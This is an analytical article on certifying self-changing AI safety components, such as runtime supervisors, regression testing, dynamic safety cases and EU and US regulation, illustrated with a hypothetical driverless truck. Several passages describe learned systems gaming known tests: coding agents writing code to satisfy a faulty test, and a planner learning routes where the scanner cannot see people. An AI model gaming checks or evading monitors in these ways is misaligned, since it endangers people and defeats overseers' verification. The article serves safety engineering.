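Even if engineers test a system after every change and steadily add new tests, the system can pass every test at every stage and still be unsafe throughout. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves this in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*.

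The construction is simple. Number the possible inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. At stage t, the testers try inputs 0 to t. Now let version t of the system behave as follows:

- for an input w ≤ t, it gives the correct output
- for an input w > t, it gives a wrong output

Version 3 passes tests 0 to 3 and fails on input 4. The testers add input 4, but by then the system has become version 4, which handles input 4 and fails on input 5. Every version scores 100%, so testers who see only these results cannot distinguish the system from one that is correct on every input.

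A more general theorem in the paper covers any finite set of tests that a program can compute for each stage. It assumes the verifier judges the system only by its behaviour in those tests and approves any system that passes them all. The proof constructs a system that is right on the tested inputs and wrong on the rest.

This argument depends only partly on self-modification. Version 3 alone shows that finite testing cannot prove a program correct for unlimited inputs. The changing versions also show that extending the tests after each change does not necessarily help.

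A verifier that could read this system's code would immediately see the cut-off at t. But Gumbau Mezquita proves separately that, under certain conditions, even verifiers that can read code have no general method for deciding whether a program's next self-modification will preserve its safety status. The proof builds on Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Engineers may still be able to prove that a particular program stays safe, especially if they designed it to make the proof possible.

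### What the result means for a truck

The proof doesn't apply to a truck, because it needs an unlimited supply of inputs and a truck's inputs are limited. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can certify a fixed, finite system, although the search may take impossibly long in the worst case. How much such a search helps depends on the component.

The truck's software adjusts its braking distance between 4 and 6 metres. If it distinguishes 200 speeds, 100 loads and 21 distances, there are 420,000 combinations (200 × 100 × 21). At 1,000 simulated tests a second, engineers could try them all in seven minutes. If the simulation is accurate, these tests would reveal any error in any version that stays within those settings.

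The person detector, by contrast, has a finite number of possible inputs. A grey image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256³⁰⁷²⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with about 740,000 digits. The proof for unlimited inputs therefore does not apply directly, but the same construction works whenever the tests leave out some inputs, and here they leave out almost all of them.

The result also gives no probability of failure. Gumbau Mezquita explicitly does not claim that such a system is likely to arise by accident. The construction relies on knowing the tests in advance. If testers instead draw fresh cases at random from real operation after the version is fixed, a detector that fails in 1% of encounters has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004% chance of passing all 1,000 independent tests. Gumbau Mezquita objects that statistical certification merely turns the impossibility into a silent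 reliability risk. That is true, but safety engineers already accept a stated residual risk, as in the SIL limits.

The theorem is more worrying when a system selects its own updates by their scores on a known set of tests. Failures outside those tests don't lower an update's score, and optimisation can produce failures that would not arise by accident. The coding agents that Vaid studied came close to this when they wrote code to satisfy one faulty test.

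If a system starts using a new version of its software before the checks on that version are complete, it runs software that has not been fully checked until they finish. A truck that updates itself every 24 hours and needs six hours of checks each time would spend a quarter of its time in this state. The manufacturer can avoid this by keeping the old version in service until the checks are complete, but any fault the update was meant to fix then remains for those six hours.

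## Can a self-changing component be kept within safe limits?

Engineers who cannot check every version of a self-changing component can still limit what it can make the machine do. They let the component keep learning but add a simpler mechanism that can override it, which is the dependability strategy Bloomfield and Rushby favour. The limit holds only if the simpler mechanism detects danger in time and a safe action is still available.

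### A simple supervisor for a complex component

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in 2001. It pairs a high-performance controller that is not guaranteed to be safe with a simpler, less capable one that keeps the machine out of danger. A monitor selects which one controls the machine. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed the design for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating control software while a machine was running. They have since used it in flight control and spacecraft, as *GURU* (2026) notes.

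The monitor has to switch before breaking a safety rule becomes unavoidable. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, distinguish the states that break no safety rule from the smaller set from which the machine can still avoid breaking one. The monitor must keep the machine within the smaller set. A truck heading towards a worker 1 metre away at 3 metres per second has not hit anyone yet, but it is already outside the smaller set because it can no longer brake in time.

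*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, proves that such a design is safe whatever the learned component proposes, provided that the supervisor's check never passes an unsafe action and that a safe fallback always exists. The supervisor executes a proposal if it passes the check. If it fails, the supervisor asks for a revised proposal and checks that too. If both fail, the supervisor uses its own fallback. The proof does not depend on the learned component's parameters, so it remains valid when they change.

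Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 covers similar designs. One has a back-up without AI that takes over when a detector finds a problem. Another has a supervision function, sometimes called a safety cage, that keeps the AI's output within safe limits. A third combines several learned models by voting. TR 5469 adds that fixed output limits usually do not suit moving machines, because a machine does not respond instantly to a command. The limits have to depend on the machine's current state, such as its speed and its distance from a person.

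*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes how a supervisor can adjust a command slightly, switch briefly to a planned manoeuvre, or keep control until certain conditions are met. For the truck, these interventions might mean reducing speed slightly, braking until the path is clear, or staying still until someone presses a reset button.

### The truck at 3 metres per second

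Suppose the manufacturer builds a faster truck with better brakes. It travels at 3 metres per second, takes half a second to react, and then slows by 1.5 metres per second each second. A learned planner chooses its route and speed and keeps adapting in operation. To stop, the truck needs

vt + v²/2a = 3 × 0.5 + 3²/(2 × 1.5) = 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 metres

A conventional laser scanner forces the truck to brake when anything in its path is within 5 metres. That distance includes a half-metre margin, so the truck stops half a metre short of a worker standing in the aisle, however badly the planner has learned.

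The planner must not be able to speed the truck up during the reaction time. If the truck accelerated by 1 metre per second each second until the brakes gripped, it would reach 3.5 metres per second and need 5.7 metres to stop. The truck therefore also needs a separate speed limiter that the planner cannot change. The other assumptions concern the scanner, the brakes, the floor and the person.

| Assumption | How it might fail | Truck's speed on reaching the person |
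|---|---|---|
| The floor gives enough grip | A wet floor reduces braking to 1 m/s² | 1.4 m/s |
| The brakes grip within half a second | A worn part delays them to one second | 1.7 m/s |
| The person stands still | The person walks towards the truck at 1.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| The scanner detects the person | A worker is lying below its beam | 3.0 m/s |

Engineers can measure braking on a wet floor and inspect the brakes every week, which is much easier than assessing millions of changing parameters. They can also allow for poor conditions in advance by assuming wet-floor braking everywhere, but if they keep the 5-metre trigger, they must then lower the top speed to about 2.5 metres per second.

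The scanner limits only one hazard, a collision ahead. The planner could still make the truck tip its load on a bend or block a fire exit, and each of those hazards would need its own limit.

### When the supervisor has to recognise something

The scanner works without AI because it only needs to detect that something is there. Bansal and colleagues use the same principle for cars. Their supervisor groups laser measurements into objects by a conventional method, and earlier work by some of the same researchers showed when this method is certain to detect an obstacle. An obstacle at distance x must have a height y of at least

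y = kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the method. Suppose k is 0.05 and b is 0.1 metres for a scanner on the truck. Detection of a person lying on the floor, 0.25 metres high, is then certain only within 3 metres. The truck would have to stay at about 2 metres per second to stop in time with the same margin.

Some hazards are harder to define by shape. If the truck has to drive through plastic strip curtains, a scanner will stop it at every curtain, and it may take a trained model to tell a curtain from a person standing behind it. The supervisor would then need to use AI. TR 5469 allows this if engineers can justify how independent the supervisor is from the component it watches. However, the supervisor would need the same kind of evidence that was missing for the original detector, so removing the curtains would probably be cheaper. A monitor built by Yatbaz and colleagues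 raised an alarm on 76% of good frames when set to catch 95% of bad ones.

### When stopping is not safe

A supervisor can protect people around a truck by stopping it, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. Its fallback has to be a manoeuvre, such as an emergency landing, and the supervisor must take over while that manoeuvre is still possible. Suppose an unmanned aircraft glides 10 metres forward for every metre it descends. From a height of 300 metres, it can reach a landing field 3 kilometres away in still air. At that height, the supervisor must intervene before the planner takes the aircraft more than 3 kilometres from the field, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

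A walking robot has a similar problem, because it may fall if its motors stop. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, pair a controller that keeps learning on the real robot with a simpler one based on a physical model. They measure how close the robot is to danger with a single number,

V(s) = sᵀPs

where s describes the robot's state, including its speed and height, and P is a matrix that defines the safe region. V is 0 at the centre of the region and 1 at its edge. When V reaches a threshold below 1, the simpler controller takes over for a set time, and its actions replace the learner's unsafe ones in the training data.

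A later version, *Real-DRL* (2025), kept a real four-legged robot safe in tests that included kicks, sideways pushes and loads of about 4 pounds dropped on its back. A controller trained only in simulation could not keep the same robot safe. After twenty 15-second episodes, the learner could walk safely without the back-up. As the robot gets closer to danger, the learner draws more of its training examples from near the edge of the safe region, which counteracts its tendency to forget rare cases.

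In a simulated landscape with rough ground and ice, the system finished a course in 45 seconds, while the back-up controller alone took 56 seconds. Four competing designs fell or hit an obstacle, including two that had their own supervisors. The back-up's guarantee holds only if the error in its physical model stays below a fixed bound. *Real-DRL* adds a mechanism that estimates this error and tries to compensate if it grows too large. These results are promising for learning in operation, but a few demonstrations on one robot cannot establish a failure rate.

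### When the supervisor intervenes too often

A cautious supervisor can make a machine safe but nearly useless. TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too simple, the AI can end up only imitating the limiter, which removes the reason for having the AI.

Bansal and colleagues measured this drawback in a driving simulator. They made the AI miss a parked obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road, and ran each design ten times in two situations.

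| Design | Runs with a collision, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| AI with a plain supervisor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| AI with a supervisor that uses the AI's lane data | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The plain supervisor prevented every collision but also stopped the car for obstacles that were not in its way. The improved version also used the lane's location, so it could ease off the accelerator instead. In a separate simulation, the supervisor reported the missed obstacle to the planner, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs in which it might otherwise have had to stop. All the obstacles were stationary, and the method's guarantee does not cover people crossing the road.

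Bansal and colleagues consider the AI's lane data acceptable because lane detection does not depend on obstacle detection and a car needs correct lane data to drive safely anyway. But in their test both came from one network reading the same sensors, so glare might disrupt both at once. As an invented example, suppose both fail, and that the lane fault alone would cause a crash in 20% of cases and the missed obstacle alone in 90%. If wrong lane data mislead the improved supervisor half the time, their formulas give a crash probability of 20% with the plain supervisor, 56% with the improved one and 92% with none. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but it would not be marginal in this example.

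The truck can avoid many needless stops without any AI if the trigger distance depends on its speed. At 1 metre per second it needs only 0.83 metres to stop, or 1.33 with the margin, so it can pass a shelf that would make a faster truck stop. Having several fallbacks can also help. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a mobile robot switches between verified controllers according to the situation, which gives the learned controller more freedom to act. Tests on physical hardware supported the approach.

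### When the learner adapts to its supervisor

A planner that learns under supervision may come to rely on being corrected. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents on simulated tasks, such as docking a spacecraft, and tested them with and without the supervisor. The table shows results for one training method and one type of supervisor. Some agents lost points during training whenever the supervisor intervened.

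| Docking task | Penalty for interventions | Success with supervisor | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The agents in the first row had clearly become dependent. Penalties made this less likely but did not rule it out, and agents trained the same way differed depending on their random starting values.

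*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) treats such dependence as harmless if the supervisor always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports keeping it on by proving that a supervisor need not reduce the performance a learner eventually reaches.

For the truck, however, dependence could be dangerous even with the scanner on. Suppose the scanner fails to detect one hazard in 10,000. If the planner needs a forced stop once in 1,000 hours, the truck meets 10⁻⁷ undetected hazards per hour. If the planner learns to drive fast and rely on the scanner to trigger braking, it may need a forced stop every hour, which raises the rate to 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is 100 times the upper limit for SIL 2, although the scanner is as good as before. The manufacturer should therefore monitor how often the scanner intervenes and withdraw a planner that needs it too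 often.

Penalties can also backfire. A planner that loses points for every forced stop could learn to slow down near people, but it could also learn to prefer routes where shelves hide people from the scanner until it is too late to stop.

### Controls on each update

A supervisor limits the damage from a bad update, and further controls can stop the update from taking effect. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey self-evolving AI in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* and describe the central problem as controlling which changes persist, since later versions inherit them. They cover methods that include limiting what an update may alter and checking each update before the system stores it for reuse.

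A permitted range works well for a quantity with a physical meaning, such as a braking distance limited to between 4 and 6 metres, but poorly for the parameters of a neural network, because a small change in them can reverse the decision on a borderline image. Engineers should instead limit the network's effect on the truck, for example by restricting the planner to approved aisles and speeds.

Regression tests check that an update has not broken something that worked. For example, the manufacturer could run each new detector on 3,000 varied images of crouching workers that the old detector got right, and reject the new one if it misses any. A detector that misses 0.1% of such images has about a 5% chance of passing.

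This protection weakens if the software keeps trying. If it produces a new candidate every night, each with the same 0.1% defect, the probability that at least one passes within 30 nights is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

To keep that probability at 5%, the manufacturer would need about 6,400 images for each test. It would also have to replace them regularly, or the software could learn to pass the test without getting better at detecting crouching workers.

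The new version can then run on working trucks without any control over them, while engineers compare its decisions with the old version's. If the two disagree on 0.1% of frames, at 20 frames a second, each truck records 72 disagreements an hour. Engineers could start with those where the scanner also detected something nearby. The method suits a detector better than a planner, because the truck keeps following the old planner's route and never reaches the situations that the new one would create.

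In a staged release, the new version controls only a few trucks at first. If ten trucks each run for 100 hours without a dangerous failure, this rules out only dangerous failure rates above about 3 × 10⁻³ per hour, which is 3,000 times the SIL 2 limit. That is very weak evidence of safety, but a bad version would endanger only the staff around ten trucks instead of a thousand.

Rollback restores the previous version if problems appear. An agent's notes and tools must be restored along with its model, or the cause of the problem may remain. The old version must also still suit its surroundings. If the warehouse raised the speed limit after the update, restoring software approved for the lower speed could create a new hazard.

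### Formal checks and their limits

Mathematical proof could in principle replace some of these tests, but Bansal and colleagues point out that formal verification of neural networks takes a lot of computation and does not scale to the large networks in modern driving systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as infeasible, and recommends supervisors partly for that reason. Engineers can verify the supervisor more easily. If the proof covers every command the planner could give, they only need to repeat it when the supervisor, the brakes or the permitted speed changes.

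*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies formal checks to a robot that inspects a nuclear store. A simple controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and halts it at a higher one. Two model-checking programs examine every state that a model of the robot can reach, and one of them also calculates the probabilities of different outcomes. When the specification or the results of that program change, a tool automatically rewrites the affected parts of the safety argument, but engineers have to link the other program's results by hand.

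The researchers also plan to run checks during operation and after updates, classing each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain after a change. So far they have built only the design stage, for an illustrative scenario. Their method also checks a model of the robot, so it cannot detect that the real robot's brakes are worn.

### Safety cases that change during operation

A conventional safety case describes the system on the day of approval. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) points out that learning in operation can invalidate an argument an assessor has already accepted. To address this, researchers have proposed dynamic safety cases, which are updated with new evidence while the system runs. An early example is ENTRUST, from *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017). When an unmanned underwater vehicle changed its configuration,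 the software verified the new configuration against three requirements and added the results to a partly completed argument.

A self-changing component can be kept within safe limits when a program can verify each configuration. For learned components, the evidence is usually statistical, and methods for calculating confidence in a safety case mostly work only at design time, according to *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024). Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) try to extend such a calculation to the running system in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. Their example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks that found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.7%) in tests.

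Simply adding new results to the old ones would reveal a problem too slowly. If the detector missed 10 of the next 20 cones, the overall detection rate would fall only to 95.3%, despite the obvious fault. The new method instead attaches a safety performance indicator to the claim, such as a limit on the share of nearby cones that the detector may miss. Confidence rises gradually while the detector stays within the limit, but a violation immediately turns some of the belief in the claim into disbelief. This gives a faster warning, but the resulting confidence is no longer an exact probability.

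Herd, Heinemann and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. A real truck has no record of the people its detector has missed, so it would need an independent reference, such as the laser scanner. It should also count only encounters with people, because otherwise a week of empty aisles would increase confidence in the detector without testing it.

Xiaofei Zhao's AAAI conference paper *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026) connects the safety case to the release process. In its Composable Assurance Framework, each piece of evidence is a machine-readable statement tied to a particular dataset or model. Rules combine these statements into a safety case, and an automatic gate blocks any release that fails the policy. After a change, the system rechecks only the parts that depend on what changed.

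Zhao illustrates the framework with a chatbot. Its 8,000 documents are 95% accurate, and an update adds 2,000 that are 80% accurate, so the system calculates

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 92%

In operation, the policy alerts engineers if the chatbot's rate of factual errors reaches 3%, and restores the previous version if the rate exceeds 4%. In a worked example on a prototype, not a field trial, the rate rises from 2% to 5%, which triggers both responses.

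The framework would be less effective for the truck. An average like the 92% could hide a group of images in which every crouching worker is mislabelled. Rechecking only what depends on a change saves little work when retraining may alter all of a detector's behaviour. A rollback threshold also works only if errors are frequent. A company cannot wait for enough injuries to estimate a rate, so it would have to use warning signs such as forced stops. Zhao accepts that some judgements are hard to measure and proposes that the gate also require signed approval from human experts.

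Opinions differ on how much control such a safety case should have over the system. *ACCESS* (2024) recommends that its automatic evaluation only report whether the argument is still valid and never control the system, although the system may act on the report. This seems wise for the truck, because an error in the evaluation software could then not operate the brakes directly.

### Should a system certify itself?

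*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes dynamic self-certification, in which a machine continually checks whether it is still within the limits under which it was certified. The machine has a "self model" of what its parts can do and a "safety model" of the limits, which engineers derive from the original safety case. Monitors compare the two, and a decision-making program chooses a response.

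In the paper's example, an unmanned aircraft must report its status to the operator at least once a second, and its antenna is damaged. The self model shows that the aircraft can no longer send messages, so a monitor detects that it cannot meet the requirement. The aircraft may find another way to send reports, but if it has no other option, it makes an emergency landing. If the damage affects only reception, the aircraft can still meet this requirement. The paper describes an architecture but reports no trial. The researchers expected to write the first monitors by hand, because extracting the limits automatically from a long safety case would be very difficult.

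One such limit for the truck would be its braking. With the scanner set to 5 metres, the truck can only just stop within that distance from 3 metres per second if its brakes slow it by 1.3 metres per second each second. If they slow it by only 1.2, it needs 5.25 metres. A truck that measures its own braking could detect this and reduce its speed before anybody steps in front of it.

One objection is that nobody should certify their own work. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) itself defines certification as something an independent body decides, usually with external review. A machine's self-assessment does not meet that definition, and it may share the faults it is supposed to find. If a faulty speed sensor makes the truck overestimate its braking, both its driving and its check will rely on the wrong figure. The truck can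 also check only the limits that somebody wrote down, so it could lose its ability to recognise crouching workers without any monitor reporting a fault.

The 2018 proposal partly avoids the objection because it does not require a system to recertify itself. The system only detects that it is leaving or about to leave its certified limits, and acts to keep the problem from getting worse. "Self-monitoring" would be a more accurate name for this. An independent assessor can examine the monitors before approval, like any other safety software.

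This suggests a general rule that self-changing machines may restrict their own permissions but not extend them. A truck with worn brakes can lower its own top speed from 3 to 2 metres per second if engineers have assessed the slower speed. Raising the top speed to 3.5 would make the scanner's 5-metre setting too short, so people outside the system must make that decision, unless an authority has approved the change in advance.

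## Which self-changing safety software do regulators accept?

Some authorities approve changes before the software makes them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does so for medical devices, and the EU's AI Act has a similar rule for several kinds of product. Other authorities expect the approved version to stay unchanged. The table compares whether they allow a product's behaviour to change after approval without a new approval.

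| Products | Answer |
|---|---|
| Machinery in the EU, from January 2027 | Probably, within limits the manufacturer assessed beforehand, but no rule says so explicitly |
| Lifts, medical devices and some other products in the EU, from August 2028 | Yes, if the provider determined and documented the change at the first assessment |
| Medical devices in the US | Yes, if the FDA has authorised a plan that covers the change |
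| Aircraft in the US and the EU | No established route for learning in operation |
| Cars under UN rules | Yes, for updates that leave the approved characteristics unaffected |

### European machinery law

Driverless trucks sold in Europe count as machinery, so from 20 January 2027 new ones must comply with the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive.

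Most manufacturers may assess their own machines. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions, which include safety components whose safety functions depend on "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Machines with such a system built in are also on the list, but only the system needs outside assessment. If the manufacturer buys a detector that has already had this assessment, the truck does not need another one just because it contains the detector.

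A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by an EU member state, carries out the assessment. The manufacturer can choose among three procedures:

- In a type examination, the notified body examines the design and a specimen, then issues a certificate valid for up to five years.
- Under full quality assurance, it approves and audits the manufacturer's whole system for design, production and testing.
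- In unit verification, it examines and certifies a machine individually, which would be impractical for a thousand trucks.

Annex III contains the technical requirements. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. The risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution.

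The control systems of self-evolving machines that operate with varying levels of autonomy must meet further requirements. They must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. They must also record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer stores for a year. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. All machines must have a log, kept for five years, of the safety software versions uploaded after sale.

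The regulation therefore bans hazardous changes but not learning itself. Its requirements would probably apply to the truck as follows under a type examination.

| Change in the truck | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| The software adjusts the braking distance between 4 and 6 metres, and engineers assessed the whole range | Allowed, because the change stays within the approved limits |
| The manufacturer retrains the frozen person detector and releases a new version | The notified body must approve an addition to the certificate |
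| The detector retrains itself every night and controls the brakes | Not allowed, unless the manufacturer can show that no night's learning could create a hazard |
| A route planner keeps learning, while a fixed scanner and speed limiter provide the protection | Allowed, and the planner needs no third-party assessment if it has no safety function |

The last row gives manufacturers a legal as well as a technical reason to put a runtime supervisor around a learning component. It is also more permissive than the grid in TR 5469, which, read literally, would not let the planner learn in operation.

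The approach in the second row could become expensive. Under a type examination, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about every modification that may affect conformity, and each one needs additional approval. A manufacturer that retrains its detector monthly could need 60 such approvals during one five-year certificate. Full quality assurance looks more flexible, because the manufacturer has to report changes to its quality system, but the regulation does not require an additional approval for each new product version. The audits would then need to be good enough to show that the manufacturer's own tests would catch a bad update.

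The regulation also requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that calls for certain additional protective measures. Learning that the manufacturer planned from the start is not a substantial modification, but the limits in Annex III still apply to it.

### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

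The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". A detector that retrains itself every night has it under any interpretation, but people disagree about whether frozen models, which are far more common, also do.

The narrower reading covers only software that learns in operation. Its best support is recital 55 in the regulation's preamble, which exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen detector cannot learn after it leaves the laboratory. The word "self" also suggests that the machine makes the change, whereas engineers train and release a frozen model. If legislators had wanted to include every trained model, they would have needed only the phrase "using machine learning approaches", without "self-evolving".

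The broader reading includes frozen models. Its supporters can point to the same recital, because nobody programmed the detector to recognise people the way an engineer programs a timer. They can also cite recital 54, which explains why outside assessment is needed and mentions data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A neural network still depends on its data and is still opaque after it is frozen. On the narrower reading, a manufacturer could avoid outside assessment of a very opaque detector by freezing it.

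Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favours the broader reading. It argues that the law covers behaviour that emerged from learning, whenever the learning took place. Its example is a pre-trained network that monitors manufacturing equipment for anomalies and responds to new patterns. Intertek cites no specific provision for this view, and it sells services that manufacturers would need more often if the view prevailed.

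The narrower reading fits the wording of the law better, although the broader one is closer to the reasons given in the recitals. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but do not bind them, so only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. Until then, a cautious manufacturer would probably go to a notified body, because an unnecessary assessment costs little compared with withdrawing a fleet of trucks.

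The dispute matters less for a detector sold separately, because Annex I has a separate entry for protective devices that detect people. A company selling such a device may assess it without a notified body only if it follows harmonised standards (European standards that give a presumption of compliance with the law) covering all the relevant requirements. These standards do not yet exist for AI detectors, so even a frozen detector sold separately would need outside assessment.

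In April 2025, an industry representative asked the European Commission whether manufacturers would be exempt if the standards were late. The Commission answered that the law did not allow them to avoid third-party assessment in such cases, according to its minutes of the meeting, *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025).

Driverless trucks are not on the list. On the narrower reading, the manufacturer could therefore do its own assessment of a frozen detector built into the truck, though it would need a notified body to sell the same detector separately.

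The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation that should help. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status page last updated on 11 November 2026, reports that four draft chapters came out on 19 October and that the expert group endorsed them on 5 November. They cover protection against corruption of software and data, seating and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The draft on AI safety functions was not among them. The expert group had made AI a priority in April, but the editorial group reported in October that it had not fully approved that draft.

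On 11 November, therefore, ten weeks before the regulation applied, manufacturers still had no official explanation of "self-evolving". The complete guide, which was due by the end of the year, will not be binding. The Commission told the expert group that it would offer examples and best practices, and leave binding interpretation to the Court.

The delay may reflect how little experience there is. At the April 2025 meeting, the rapporteur from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested this might be because few machines seemed to use AI for safety. The notified bodies had set up a working group on the subject, but its discussions were still to come at their next meetings.

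### How machinery left the AI Act's direct rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under certain product laws. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These requirements originally applied directly to high-risk systems in products covered by the Machinery Regulation, so the maker of a learning detector would have had to comply with both laws.

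The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates its publication to 24 July, and the Omnibus took effect three days later. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

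The main argument for the move was that it would avoid duplication. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says AI safety components in machines previously faced a possible dual obligation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer will in principle no longer have to assess the component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under machinery law. There was also a practical problem, because the Commission could give no definite answer when Ireland asked the expert group in April 2025 whether machines would need two different notified bodies. A commentary on Mondaq links the change to concern about European competitiveness and calls it a pragmatic fix, with one set of rules and one route to compliance.

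The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects to the change, arguing that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication and that workers will now lack equivalent AI rules until 2028. It adds that manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. Its article in Social Europe describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver stops in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused the failure.

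The complaint about the waiting period is weaker than it appears, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028. Those requirements would not have applied to machinery before then even if it had stayed in Section A. The postponement delayed protection by a year, but it did so for other products as well.

The objection about content is stronger, because nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will carry over the requirements. The ETUC's example also shows a gap in the rules on records. The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machines to record safety-related decisions, but only so that manufacturers can demonstrate conformity to an authority that makes a reasoned request. This gives the forklift driver and the safety representative no right to see the data. If a frozen detector does not count as self-evolving,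 this rule does not require the truck to record anything.

The ETUC also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The adopted text makes this unlikely because it includes any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and any component whose failure endangers people. It excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, with no bearing on safety. The truck's detector is clearly a safety component, while whether a route planner is one would depend on what its failure could cause.

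The term "self-evolving" is undefined, and its meaning may matter more than this definition. An AI safety component is high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment. If a built-in frozen detector is not self-evolving, the truck may not need that assessment, and the detector would then not have to meet the new AI requirements written to replace those of the AI Act.

### Changes determined in advance

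Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes.

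For example, a lift might use a learned sensor to decide when its doors can close. The provider could document that the sensor adjusts its threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 to suit the lighting in each building, and show by testing that it detects people reliably across that range. Adjustments within that range would then need no new assessment. The documentation would not cover a later change to a new kind of camera.

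The Act does not specify how precise the description has to be. An assessor can test a description such as "the threshold stays between 0.4 and 0.6", but not one such as "the system will become more accurate through experience". For a neural network, the provider would have to set such limits on the system's output or performance, not on its parameters.

This rule still matters for products that remain in Section A, including lifts, toys and medical devices, but it no longer applies directly to machinery. Article 43 is not on the list of provisions that the Commission must reflect in the Machinery Regulation. The list does include the AI Act's technical requirements, under which providers of systems that continue to learn must control feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. It also includes the article on quality management, which requires procedures for managing modifications.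 The Commission could therefore transfer the duties for learning systems without the rule that exempts planned changes from a new assessment, and lift manufacturers would then have clearer permission for planned learning than truck manufacturers have.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The FDA has developed advance approval further than other regulators. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer must generally make another submission to change a device that is already on the market. The FDA proposed an alternative for AI software in 2019, and Congress authorised it in 2022. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Changes that follow an authorised plan need no further submission.

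The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan have three parts, which were already in the December 2024 version. The last column shows how a manufacturer might write such a plan for the truck's detector, although the FDA has no authority over trucks.

| Part | Content | Possible entry for the truck |
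|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes that the manufacturer plans | Retrain the detector every three months on new images from the same type of camera |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change | Reject any version that misses more crouching workers than the last one, using images that the training team has never seen |
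| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks | Fewer needless stops, but possible new misses, so the laser scanner keeps control of emergency braking |

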